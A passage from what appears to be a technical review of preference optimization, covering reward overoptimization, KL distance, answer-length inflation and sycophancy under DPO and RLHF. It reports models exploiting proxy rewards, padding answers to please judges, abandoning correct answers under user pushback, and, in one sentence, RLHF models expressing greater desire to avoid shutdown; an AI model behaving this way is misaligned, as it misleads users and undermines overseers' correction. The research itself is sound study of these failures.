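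To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score reached on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak score, $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and a straight line in $M$ explained 57%. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted slightly better than its square root for this proxy. For the larger proxies, the square root fitted significantly better.

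The slow, logarithmic growth is therefore well supported, though its exact form has slightly less support. The advice on the KL budget has weaker support, because it concerns the location of the peak and the experiment tested its height. The formula is also an upper bound that levels off, so it doesn't describe the decline. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training one, and they used no human judges.

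### KL distance as a yardstick

Gao and colleagues warn against using KL distance to compare different optimization methods. Reinforcement learning moved much further than best-of-N for the same improvement (about ten times further, according to Lambert), and it also moved further before overoptimizing. For best-of-N, the KL distance is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, so even choosing among 60,000 answers gives a distance of only about 10. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, the distance grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. At the same KL distance, one method can be past its peak while the other is still improving.

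KL distance also counts changes that don't affect the quality of answers, such as new stock phrases, while a small, targeted change can matter a great deal. Suppose the reference model agrees with a mistaken user 10% of the time. A model that always agrees, but is otherwise unchanged, has a KL distance of only $\log 10$, or about 2.3 nats, per answer.

When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

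The KL distance at which quality falls can vary even with one training method. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports severe overoptimization in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model at KL distances where the 1-billion and 6.9-billion versions showed no immediate collapse. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) lowers the estimated value of tokens outside the reward model's training distribution, which avoided overoptimization at larger KL distances than a KL penalty did. KL distance is most useful for comparing updates of different sizes made with the same method on the same model.

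### DPO peaks as well

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO is also prone to this failure, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit post summaries. They also tested two related methods, IPO, whose loss is lowest at a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected answers, and SLiC, whose loss stops widening the margin once it is large enough. They used seven values of β for each method and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

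The win rate generally rose with KL distance and then fell. It fell almost immediately for the 1-billion-parameter model but held up better for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, with little or no decline under IPO. The curve Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-N curve, fitted about equally well, so the data support a peak but don't determine the shape of the curve around it. With only 256 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of up to 3 percentage points.

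At small β, the best checkpoint often came only a quarter of the way through the first epoch. Win rates then fell while KL distance kept growing. The models had not yet seen any comparison twice, so repeated passes over the same data can't explain the decline. The training loss had little relation to the win rate, so it wasn't much help in finding the best checkpoint.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the DPO loss, which depends only on the relative probabilities of the answers in each pair. Probability can therefore move to answers that appear in no pair. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers that are equally likely at first, and the data contain two conflicting judgements, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other preferring the second to the first. The loss is lowest whenever those two answers are equally likely, whether each has a probability of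 50% or almost zero. In the second case, the third answer has nearly all the probability, even though the data contain no evidence that it is good.

Excess length is evidently not the only problem when DPO moves a model too far. With a length penalty in the loss, the 2.8-billion-parameter model had a higher win rate after correction for length, but that rate still peaked and then declined, perhaps more sharply than without the penalty. At small KL distances, the model with the penalty did worse than the one without it.

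A second analysis measured how well an answer's length predicted the log-ratio of its probabilities under the trained and reference models. Length predicted this better in smaller models and at smaller KL distances. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with little capacity, or one kept close to the reference model, relies on simple features first. The analysis measured length's share of the variation, which can shrink while answers keep getting longer if other changes grow faster. The result therefore doesn't show that verbosity fades as the update grows.

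### Newer models and recipes

Recent experiments use stronger models, though mostly of similar size. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 SFT checkpoint on about 209,000 comparisons, with β from 0.2 down to 0.002. They measured gains by the average score on 11 benchmarks in maths, reasoning, coding and question answering. Standard DPO did best around β = 0.02 and lost almost all of its performance at 0.002. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) also found that a β of 0.02 worked best for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

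The collapse depended on how DPO treats rejected answers. Standard DPO pushes down the probability of every token in a rejected answer, including the correct parts. Dutulescu and colleagues weakened this push on tokens whose suppression would also make preferred answers less likely. Performance then kept improving as β fell, reaching 47.8 at β = 0.002, compared with 39.9 for the SFT checkpoint. Halving the push on all rejected tokens gave 45.7, so most of the recovery came from weakening the push overall.

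*GroupDPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern with longer training. Its method compares answers in groups, here of eight, so its β values are not comparable with those above. In one run on the same Olmo 3 checkpoint, the average maths score fell from 42.9 after 300 steps to 2.1 after 1,139. With an added term that directly raises the probability of preferred answers, the score fell only from 52.6 at step 900 to 51.5 at the end. With that term, smaller β gave better maths scores throughout the range tested. The peak therefore depends partly on the training method, and a better method can let the model move much further before scores peak. Neither of these tests measured sycophancy or overrefusal, so they don't show how those change as benchmark scores rise.

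Developers already tune the amount of preference training. *Olmo 3* (2025), which covers models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, reports that early stopping is important and that the team searched over dataset sizes for this reason. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), training on part of a set of 264,806 comparisons typically worked slightly better than training on all of it.

Where the peak lies also depends on which gains matter most. Lambert notes that the Olmo team released a checkpoint that scored higher on maths, coding and reasoning, rather than others that did better on chat benchmarks scored by a language model.

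Overoptimization is less of a concern where the reward is hard to exploit. The Olmo team dropped the KL penalty in its later reinforcement learning stage and reported no overoptimization. Much of the reward in that stage came from checking maths answers and running code, although language models still judged the open-ended chat. Where developers need a learned reward model, they can retrain it on fresh comparisons as the language model changes. If the constants $a$ and $b$ stay the same each time, Gao and colleagues' formula implies that splitting the run into $k$ such rounds moves the peak to $k$ times its original $d$. This is probably too optimistic, since the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining slows overoptimization but brings smaller gains each round.

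### How the peak changes the trade

Past the peak, the wanted gain shrinks while some side effects may still be growing. But the gain can shrink relative to a side effect well before the peak. If length and reward are jointly normal, as in the earlier example, the ideal model's average length and $d$ both rise in proportion to $1/\beta$, so length grows linearly with $d$, while the gain follows a curve that bends down.

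As an illustration, take the best-of-N curve with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, and let answers grow by 30 tokens for each unit of $d$:

| $d$ | KL distance | Gain in quality | Extra tokens | Tokens per point of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 30 | 40 |
| 2 (peak) | 4 | 1.00 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.75 | 90 | 120 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 120 | – |

Going from $d = 1$ to the peak adds 30 tokens and a quarter of a point of quality, a third of the gain that came with the first 30 tokens. A developer who stops exactly at the peak therefore avoids overoptimization but still accepts a lot of extra length for the last part of the gain. If a side effect leveled off early instead, the ratio of gain to harm could improve for a while, because the gain would still be growing and the harm would not.

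### Overoptimization without sycophancy, and the reverse

A model can be overoptimized without becoming more sycophantic, more verbose or more likely to refuse. The tornado answer to the riddle, for example, was simply wrong. Lambert gives an even clearer example, in which a model repeats the word "JavaScript" over and over.

Sycophancy can also grow without overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' sense. Their experiment measures the gap between a proxy and the gold model trained on people's judgements. They acknowledge that it does not capture the gap between those judgements and what people would want on reflection. If judges like being agreed with, a faithful gold model will also score agreement highly. Sycophancy could then rise with the gold score until that score peaks, and the usual curve would not reveal the problem.

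Beyond the peak, the side-effect scores are harder to interpret. A model that has lost most of its ability may stop giving in to users because it no longer understands them, and a pushback test could record this as less sycophancy. If a side effect seems to shrink at the largest updates, one should first check that the model can still answer ordinary questions.

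## Do answers get longer as preference optimization is pushed further?

Answers usually get longer as preference optimization is pushed further, but the pattern varies. In some experiments most of the extra length appears almost immediately, while in others answers keep getting longer as β falls. Over repeated rounds of DPO, the growth speeds up. The results depend heavily on the preference comparisons and on who judged them.

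### Longer answers in the data

Preferred answers tend to be slightly longer than rejected ones. Park and colleagues, in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in a set of Reddit summaries. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that the longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of comparisons in WebGPT (open questions with human judgements), 59.6% in Stack (technical questions ranked by upvotes) and 63.1% in RLCD (synthetic dialogues).

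Reward models turn this mild tilt into a strong preference for longer answers. When Singhal and colleagues scored eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. They found that reward models learn little from most comparisons and may rely on a small set of easy ones in which the longer answer usually wins. Balancing the data for length did not reliably help. The correlation was still 0.62 on RLCD. It disappeared on WebGPT, but the reward model then picked the preferred answer only 52.6% of the time, close to chance. With correlations this strong, the covariance rule predicts longer answers as β falls.

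The method of labelling preferences also affects length. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* labelled the same answers in two ways, either always preferring the larger model's answer or using GPT-4o's choices. Training on GPT-4o's choices produced answers about 200 characters longer on AlpacaEval's prompts.

But a length gap between preferred and rejected answers can't be the only cause. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) matched the two for length, and the model still wrote longer answers after DPO training. The paper tentatively attributes this to having too many pairs in which both answers were long.

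### Length inside the DPO loss

DPO has no separate reward model, but it does have an implicit reward, which is a sum over the tokens of an answer:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The margin $\Delta$ in the DPO loss is the difference between two such sums, before multiplying by β.

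Suppose the preferred answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.05. The margin is then

$$\Delta = 200 \times 0.05 - 100 \times 0.05 = 5$$

With β at 0.1, the implicit reward now gives the preferred answer a 62% chance of winning, up from 50%. The loss has fallen as it would if the model had learned to distinguish the two answers, even though the model treats their tokens exactly alike. If both answers had 150 tokens, the margin would still be zero.

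The sign flips if training lowers the probability of the tokens. A drop of 0.05 per token makes the margin −5, which is worse than at the start, so the gradient pushes harder on the pair. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) found this kind of imbalance in 1,000 sampled pairs. During DPO training, the loss was large when the preferred answer was longer and small when it was shorter. Training therefore concentrated on the pairs that teach the model to write more.

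A model's answers can also get much longer without the model moving far in KL distance. If an SFT checkpoint has a 1% probability of stopping after each token, its answers average 100 tokens. If training halves that probability and changes nothing else, answers average 200 tokens, but the KL distance is only about 0.3 nats per answer. This may partly explain why Park and colleagues found only a weak link between KL distance and length.

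Park and colleagues also tested how well length predicts the implicit reward. On the training answers it predicted little or nothing, but on the trained model's own answers it explained 30 to 46% of the variance. They concluded that DPO exploits its implicit reward on unfamiliar answers, much as RLHF exploits a reward model. But some of this correlation follows from how the implicit reward is defined. When the answers come from the trained model, the average log-ratio at each token is a KL distance, which is never negative. The implicit reward sums these log-ratios, so it tends to grow with length even if the model has learned nothing about length.

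### How much of the reward gain is length?

*AlpacaFarm* reported this growth in length as early as 2023. The SFT model's answers averaged 278 characters, and the average rose to 570 with best-of-16 sampling and 637 with PPO.

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the improvement in reward came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on the three datasets above. They sorted the answers from before and after training by length, into bins 20 tokens wide, and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. These within-bin gains made up 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from shifting to longer answers.

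The 2% is less precise than it looks because the WebGPT answers from before and after PPO hardly overlapped in length. The share was 15% with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together. This method also can't be used to separate padding from useful detail, since both move an answer into a longer bin.

In a second experiment, they replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Simulated annotators preferred the resulting answers to the SFT model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. With the learned reward model, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%. By this measure, a reward based only on length did about as well as one trained on preferences.

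Annotators' preference for long answers does not fully explain the WebGPT results. The models trained only for length wrote 118 tokens on average, against 230 for ordinary PPO, and the extra 112 tokens brought almost no benefit. Picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave an average of 141 tokens but a win rate of only 48%, so training for length had evidently changed the answers in other ways too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetition and so pushed the model towards fuller descriptions.

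### Lower β and longer training

They also ran PPO at two values of β, which gives a small test of how length changes with the size of the update. The table shows average length in tokens, with the gain in reward over the SFT checkpoint in parentheses.

| Dataset | SFT checkpoint | β = 0.12 | β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 120 (+0.39) | 230 (+0.70) |
| RLCD | 59 | 97 (+0.80) | 94 (+1.10) |
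| Stack | 203 | 250 (+0.25) | 257 (+0.69) |

On WebGPT, length grew much faster than reward. The smaller update added about 50 tokens per point of reward, and the larger one about 190. On the other two datasets, nearly all of the extra length came with the smaller update, and reward then kept rising with little further increase in length. Stack's answers were already close to the maximum length and had little room to grow, so RLCD is the better example of length levelling off. However, the comparison covers only two settings of β, and the reward is the proxy score that PPO was optimizing.

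Park and colleagues did a similar comparison for DPO. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the dialogues and the Reddit summaries with β at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and sampled 256 answers from each version. Smaller β gave longer answers on both datasets. Without a length penalty, the DPO answers were on average about twice as long as the answers in the training data, including the preferred ones. This increase was far larger than the small length gap between preferred and rejected answers in the data.

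They also followed one run on the dialogues for two epochs, with β fixed at 0.1. Within the first tenth of an epoch, answers became almost twice as long as the SFT model's, and the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked. After that, length and KL distance rose steadily but the win rate did not improve, even though GPT-4 tends to favor long answers. The early jump in length fits the finding by Rafailov and colleagues that length predicts DPO's changes best at small KL distances.

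Doubling may be unusual, since the answers in these datasets are very short. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that DPO lengthened answers by 10 to 40% across its experiments, which included Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. Those were single before-and-after comparisons, so they don't show whether a larger update would have made answers even longer.

### Repeated rounds of DPO

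The largest increases in length come from experiments with iterative DPO. In each round, the current model writes new answers, a judge compares them, and the model trains on those comparisons.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model judge its own answers. Average answer length on AlpacaEval rose from 1,092 characters after SFT to 1,552 after one round of DPO and 2,552 after two. The raw win rate rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. The first round added about 85 characters for each percentage point of win rate gained, and the second added about 200. Yuan and colleagues note that length may have contributed to the gains.

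In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model for three rounds, using a separate 34-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. In the first round, average answer length rose from 1,376 to 2,058 characters and the length-controlled win rate rose from 17.7% to 29.4%. By the third, answers averaged about 5,600 characters and the win rate was 45.5%. Answers grew by about 60 characters per percentage point gained in the first round and about 220 per point over the next two.

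AlpacaEval was also the most favourable of their chat benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, the win rate fell from 22.1% after one round to 18.1% after three, while scores on a third benchmark, MT-Bench, barely changed. Even the AlpacaEval gains were possible without the extra length. When Liu and colleagues added a length penalty from the second round on, the model reached a length-controlled win rate of 50.5% with answers of about 2,000 characters.

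In both experiments, answers grew by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5 in the first round and about 1.6 in each later round. One plausible reason is that Liu and colleagues used the latest model as the new reference model in each round, so nothing pulled answers back towards their original length, and a constant preference for longer answers could compound. *AIPO* (2024) also describes length exploitation in iterative training as a severe problem.

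However, a new round changes more than the size of the update. It also brings new comparisons, and Yuan and colleagues used 3,964 in the first round and 6,942 in the second. Liu and colleagues also chose β separately for each round. When they trained for extra epochs on the first round's data, they found no significant gains after the first epoch. New data therefore mattered for the improvement in win rate, and may have affected length too.

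### How judges made verbosity look like progress

If the judges that label the training data and score the finished model both favor long answers, longer answers look better at both stages. The AlpacaEval leaderboard of March 2024 shows how large the effect could be. A Mistral model trained with DPO and using best-of-16 sampling averaged 2,616 characters per answer and had a raw win rate of 34.9%, while a 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters and had a raw win rate of 15.8%. After Dubois and colleagues corrected for length, the win rates were 30.0% and 30.2%, respectively.

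Written out, the regression behind this correction gives the probability that the judge prefers model $m$ to the baseline $b$ on instruction $x$:

$$\sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here the $\theta$ terms are each model's general strength, not the weights $\theta$ used earlier. The terms $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference. The instruction's difficulty is $\gamma_x$, and the $\psi$ terms set how much it affects each model. The tanh function gives length diminishing returns. Dubois and colleagues fit $\phi$, the judge's preference for length, separately for each model. Setting $\ell_m = \ell_b$ then removes the length term.

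The raw win rate can fall even when the length-controlled win rate shows an improvement. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model went from 296 to 218 words per answer after further SFT and DPO on 3,200 human-written examples. Its raw win rate fell from 14.7% to 12.6%, while its length-controlled win rate rose from 13.9% to 23.3%. The SFT step may account for the shorter answers, so this result isn't good evidence that DPO can make a model more concise.

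Length control removes the advantage longer answers get in the win rate, but it doesn't penalize them for being longer. If an update doubled the length of every answer without changing the content, the length-controlled win rate would ideally stay the same, even though users would have twice as much to read. A stable score is therefore no evidence against verbosity, and checking for it still requires token counts.

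Some of the extra length may also be useful. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides quality into desirability, which is independent of length, and the amount of information, which depends on it. A regression on length can't easily separate useful information from padding.

Judges also differ in their preference for length more than a single correction suggests. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models 50 pairs of answers in which one answer was a version of the other padded to about 2.8 times the length. The share of choices for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With 50 pairs, the last two values are hard to tell from zero. All five models usually chose a complete answer over a truncated one.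 The same preference training could therefore produce quite different amounts of padding depending on which model labels the data.

Formatting had a larger effect than length for every judge except Llama 3.3 70B, for which the two were about equal. Soumik's scores for the judges' preference for Markdown (headings, lists and bold type) over plain prose with the same content ranged from +0.10 to +0.76. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose Markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73 to 97% of the time. The length-controlled win rate doesn't correct for formatting, although Dubois and colleagues note that the same regression could include other features.

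### Newer recipes

Several recent recipes change the DPO loss to use the average log-ratio per token instead of the sum. *Limite 1B* (2026) does so because a summed reward partly reflects length. Both answers in the earlier calculation would then average 0.05 per token, so the margin would be zero. *Limite 1B* sets β to 5, and *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the same loss and β with OLMo 2's preference data.

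The averaged loss divides by the number of tokens, so a β of 5 gives each token's log-ratio a weight of $5/|y|$. This is 0.025 for an answer of 200 tokens and 0.005 for one of 1,000, within or below the usual range for standard DPO, so a β of 5 is not an extremely tight constraint. Comparing β across the two losses is therefore misleading, and the averaged loss in effect constrains long answers less.

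Averaging removes only one of the two causes, because judges may still prefer longer answers. *SimPO* (2024), a method that averages over tokens and drops the reference model, produced shorter answers with averaging than without it. Its answers were shorter than standard DPO's in one group of experiments and up to 26% longer in others. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that averaging reduces the length problem, but that DPO can still learn shortcuts from differences in formatting.

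Developers can also choose preference data with length in mind. *Olmo 3* promoted concise answers in the preference data for its Instruct models. The 32-billion-parameter version's length-controlled win rate rose from 42.2% at the SFT checkpoint to 69.7% after DPO. A gain that large is unlikely to come from length alone, but the result covers only one size of update.

*QLPO* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) describes how reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers also tends to produce long reasoning traces. That is a different phenomenon, because the model may need those tokens to solve the problem.

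None of this newer work measures length while changing only the size of the preference update. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) varies β but reports accuracy on maths problems, and gives answer lengths separately by model and dataset. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer* varies the learning rate and tracks the loss on held-out comparisons, which doesn't measure whether answers got longer. The clearest evidence on β and length under DPO is still the 2024 experiment by Park and colleagues, which tested three values of β on one small model.

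## Does more preference training make a model more sycophantic?

More preference training has made some models more sycophantic and others less so. The preference data seem to matter more than the amount of training, although more training does increase sycophancy when the data favour it. The effect also depends on the kind of sycophancy, as Tülu 3's scores on the pushback and opinion tests changed in opposite directions.

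### Two early studies of RLHF runs

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer et al., 2022) compared models of up to 52 billion parameters after different amounts of RLHF, from none to 1,000 steps. On opinion tests, larger models sided with the user more often, and the largest did so on over 90% of questions about philosophy and language research. The number of RLHF steps made little difference. Even base models, trained only on next-token prediction, were about as sycophantic as those trained with RLHF.

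The runs were long enough to change other behaviour, since more RLHF made the models express stronger political views and a greater desire to avoid shutdown. But a score above 90% has little room to rise, so the flat result is weaker evidence about the largest models. The result may not hold for all base models either. Yao and colleagues recount that the blogger nostalgebraist reran part of the test on OpenAI's base models in 2023 and found little or no sycophancy.

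Sharma and colleagues tracked sycophancy during the reinforcement learning run that produced Claude 2 and found that two kinds increased. The model gave more favourable feedback on a text when the user said they liked it, and it more often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Both habits were already present when the run began. But best-of-N sampling with the same reward model reduced a third kind, in which the model adopts a wrong answer the user has suggested.

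When the reward model was prompted to favour truthful answers over sycophantic ones, best-of-N sampling against it gave less sycophantic answers than sampling against the ordinary reward model. The amount of selection was the same, so the difference came from the reward.

### A DPO stage that more than doubled sycophancy

The most detailed evidence for an increase comes from *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested the released checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard knowledge test. Every model in the study answered all of these questions correctly at first. The user then objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." None of the objections named another answer.

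The SFT checkpoint switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time, and the DPO checkpoint did so 32% of the time. After further training with reinforcement learning, the rate was 33%. DPO raised the rate for 10 of the 11 objections, and the other never changed an answer at either checkpoint. After DPO, the rates for individual objections ranged from 0% to 92%, so the average depends heavily on which objections a test includes.

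Olmo 3's preference data consist mostly of two sets of about 125,000 pairs each. In one, Qwen3-32B wrote all the preferred answers and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote all the rejected ones. In the other, GPT-4.1 chose between answers from a pool of 23 models. Blank and colleagues trained the SFT checkpoint on each set separately. Training on the Qwen pairs raised the rate to 38% (35% in the paper's main text), and training on the GPT-4.1 pairs raised it to 21%. When they swapped the labels on the Qwen pairs, so that the small model's answers became the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

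The swap shows how strongly the data control the direction of the change, but it did not produce a model that resists pressure in general. When the objection named a wrong answer, the model trained on swapped labels still gave in 82% of the time. Its accuracy on the full MMLU was 39%, compared with 58% for the model trained on the original labels, partly because a 16-token limit cut off its wordier answers.

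The increase is surprising because the preference pairs contain almost no sycophancy to copy. Only 4% of the preference data are multi-turn conversations, and a search found 11 examples in which the user corrected a fact, none with a sycophantic reply. A judge model also scored how far each answer endorsed the user's stance. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the preferred answer 11% of the time.

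These labels discourage agreement with mistakes, so the covariance rule, applied to each prompt separately, would predict less sycophancy. The reward tilt that Shapira and colleagues measured can't explain the rise here. Training on some other difference between the preferred and rejected answers must have changed how the model handles objections, much as a habit learned on some arithmetic questions spread to others in Soubki and colleagues' experiment.

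### What the student learns from its two teachers

Blank and colleagues propose that the student picks up the difference between the two models that wrote the answers. If teacher $C$ writes every preferred answer and teacher $R$ every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

$$\log\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}$$

where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities the two teachers give to an answer. Training on this reward favours whatever $C$ does more often than $R$. If $C$ also gives in to objections more often, the student may learn that too, even from pairs that contain no objections. As a rough measure of this pull, they used the logarithm of the ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates.

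On the same test, Qwen3-32B gave in 13.6% of the time, more than 20 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%). The student was therefore nearly three times as sycophantic as the teacher whose answers it learned to prefer. Learning from a contrast between answers could explain this, but imitation alone would not. Supervised training on only the preferred answers raised the rate to just 21%. Six other methods that learn from contrasts gave rates of 32 to 45%, though with two of them, more than a quarter of the replies to objections contained no readable answer.

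To test the idea more broadly, Blank and colleagues trained 15 new students on answers from different pairs of Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 models. The log-ratio explained 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy, but that fit depends heavily on the pairs that include Qwen3-0.6B, whose near-zero rate makes the ratios extreme. Without those pairs, the published rates give only about 18%.

The teachers' size is a plausible alternative explanation. When the larger teacher wrote the preferred answers, the students' sycophancy rates ranged from 12 to 38%. When the smaller one did, five of the six students ended below 7%. The sixth rose to 18%, which supports Blank and colleagues' explanation, because its preferred teacher, OLMo 2 7B, is more sycophantic than the larger, rejected OLMo 2 32B. But a student trained to prefer Qwen3-14B's answers over Qwen3-4B's went from 12% to 25%, even though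 Qwen3-14B is slightly less sycophantic. The choice of teachers clearly matters, but it is less clear that their sycophancy is the reason.

### Sycophancy rises with the number of pairs

Blank and colleagues also varied the number of Qwen pairs while keeping the rest of the recipe the same.

| Number of pairs | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| 0 (SFT checkpoint) | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
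| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |
| about 125,000 | 38.1% |

Around 75,000 preference pairs were enough to match the released DPO checkpoint. Sycophancy grew alongside the model's ability to give preferred answers a higher probability than rejected ones, which is what DPO directly optimizes. The two increases followed very similar power laws.

This is the best available evidence that a larger preference update can increase sycophancy, because it compares several sizes of update made in the same way. But adding new pairs also adds information, so the result might not carry over to extra epochs or a smaller β. The runs also can't show whether sycophancy grew faster than usefulness, because they include no good measure of usefulness. Accuracy on MMLU stayed near 57% throughout, and learning to rank the training pairs is not the same as giving better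 answers.

Blank and colleagues found that learning the Qwen pairs better made the model more sycophantic, while learning the same pairs with the labels swapped made it less so. These results suggest that the effect depends on which responses the labels favor, although the paper concludes that sycophancy is a feature of preference learning itself.

A side experiment found less sycophancy with stronger optimization, but any of several other differences in training could explain the result. Blank and colleagues trained 24 students on subsets of 25,000 Qwen pairs with low β and high learning rates. All 24 were less sycophantic than two students trained on the same number of pairs with Olmo 3's standard recipe. But the 24 runs also cut every answer to its first 20 tokens, made eight passes over the data instead of one, and trained a small set of added weights (LoRA) instead of the whole model.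 The standard recipe also averages the DPO loss over tokens, so its β of 5 isn't comparable with the others. The 20-token limit is an obvious candidate because it removed most of the text in which the two teachers differ.

Tülu 3 8B provides a better comparison. Its official DPO stage lowered the rate from 11% to 7%. Blank and colleagues started from the same SFT checkpoint and used the same prompts, but took the preferred and rejected answers from the two Qwen models, and the rate rose to 27%.

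### Why another study finds so little effect

Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy. They compared Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B before and after preference training on three tests, SycEval's pushback test, an opinion test and ELEPHANT. In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint already had at least 92% of the preference-trained model's sycophancy score. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Across all nine, the average rise was only 0.3 points.

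Blank and colleagues also tested two of these models, so the table below shows both sets of results. The first two rows are theirs, and the other three are from Yang and colleagues. Each cell gives the score at the SFT checkpoint and then after DPO.

| Test | Olmo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Objection names no other answer | 12.5% → 31.6% | 11.4% → 7.0% |
| Objection names a wrong answer | 97.5% → 96.7% | 71.4% → 61.2% |
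| SycEval, always names a wrong answer | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Agreement with stated opinions | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| ELEPHANT | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. On Tülu 3, both found that DPO made the model better at keeping a correct answer. On Olmo 3, all three of Yang and colleagues' scores rose, accounting for three of the four increases they found. The studies differ mainly on how much Olmo 3 changed under pushback, where one found a rise of 19 points and the other 3.

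The wording of the pushback explains part of this. Every rebuttal in Yang and colleagues' test named a wrong answer. Blank and colleagues also tested rebuttals of this kind, and Olmo 3 gave in about 97% of the time both before and after DPO, so there was almost no room for DPO to increase the rate.

This ceiling is not the whole explanation, because Yang and colleagues' test started at 60% and had plenty of room to rise. They also used school maths problems and medical questions with free-form answers, while Blank and colleagues used easy multiple-choice questions with single-letter answers. After DPO, Olmo 3 abandoned more of its correct maths answers (53.5%, up from 46.9%) but fewer of its medical ones (82.2%, down from 86.7%), and the average hides both changes. Half of Yang and colleagues' rebuttals also came before the question, when the model had not yet given an answer to defend.

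How much preference training appears to contribute also depends on the starting rate. Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint had 95% of the DPO checkpoint's score on SycEval, but 40% on Blank and colleagues' main test. A claim that most of a model's sycophancy predates preference training can therefore hold on one test and not on another.

In the social test, too, DPO made Olmo 3 more sycophantic in some ways and less in others, which averages hide. ELEPHANT includes posts from people whom an online community judged to be in the wrong. After DPO, the model validated these people's feelings more often (88%, up from 74%) and avoided direct guidance more often (84%, up from 66%), but it accepted their framing of the situation less often (71%, down from 88%).

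Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the sycophancy at the SFT checkpoint may also come indirectly from preference training, because models that had already been through it wrote much of the SFT data. Later stages also matter, since the largest rise in Olmo 3's agreement with stated opinions, from 81.8% to 93.5%, came in the reinforcement learning stage after DPO.

### Following a claim and giving up an answer

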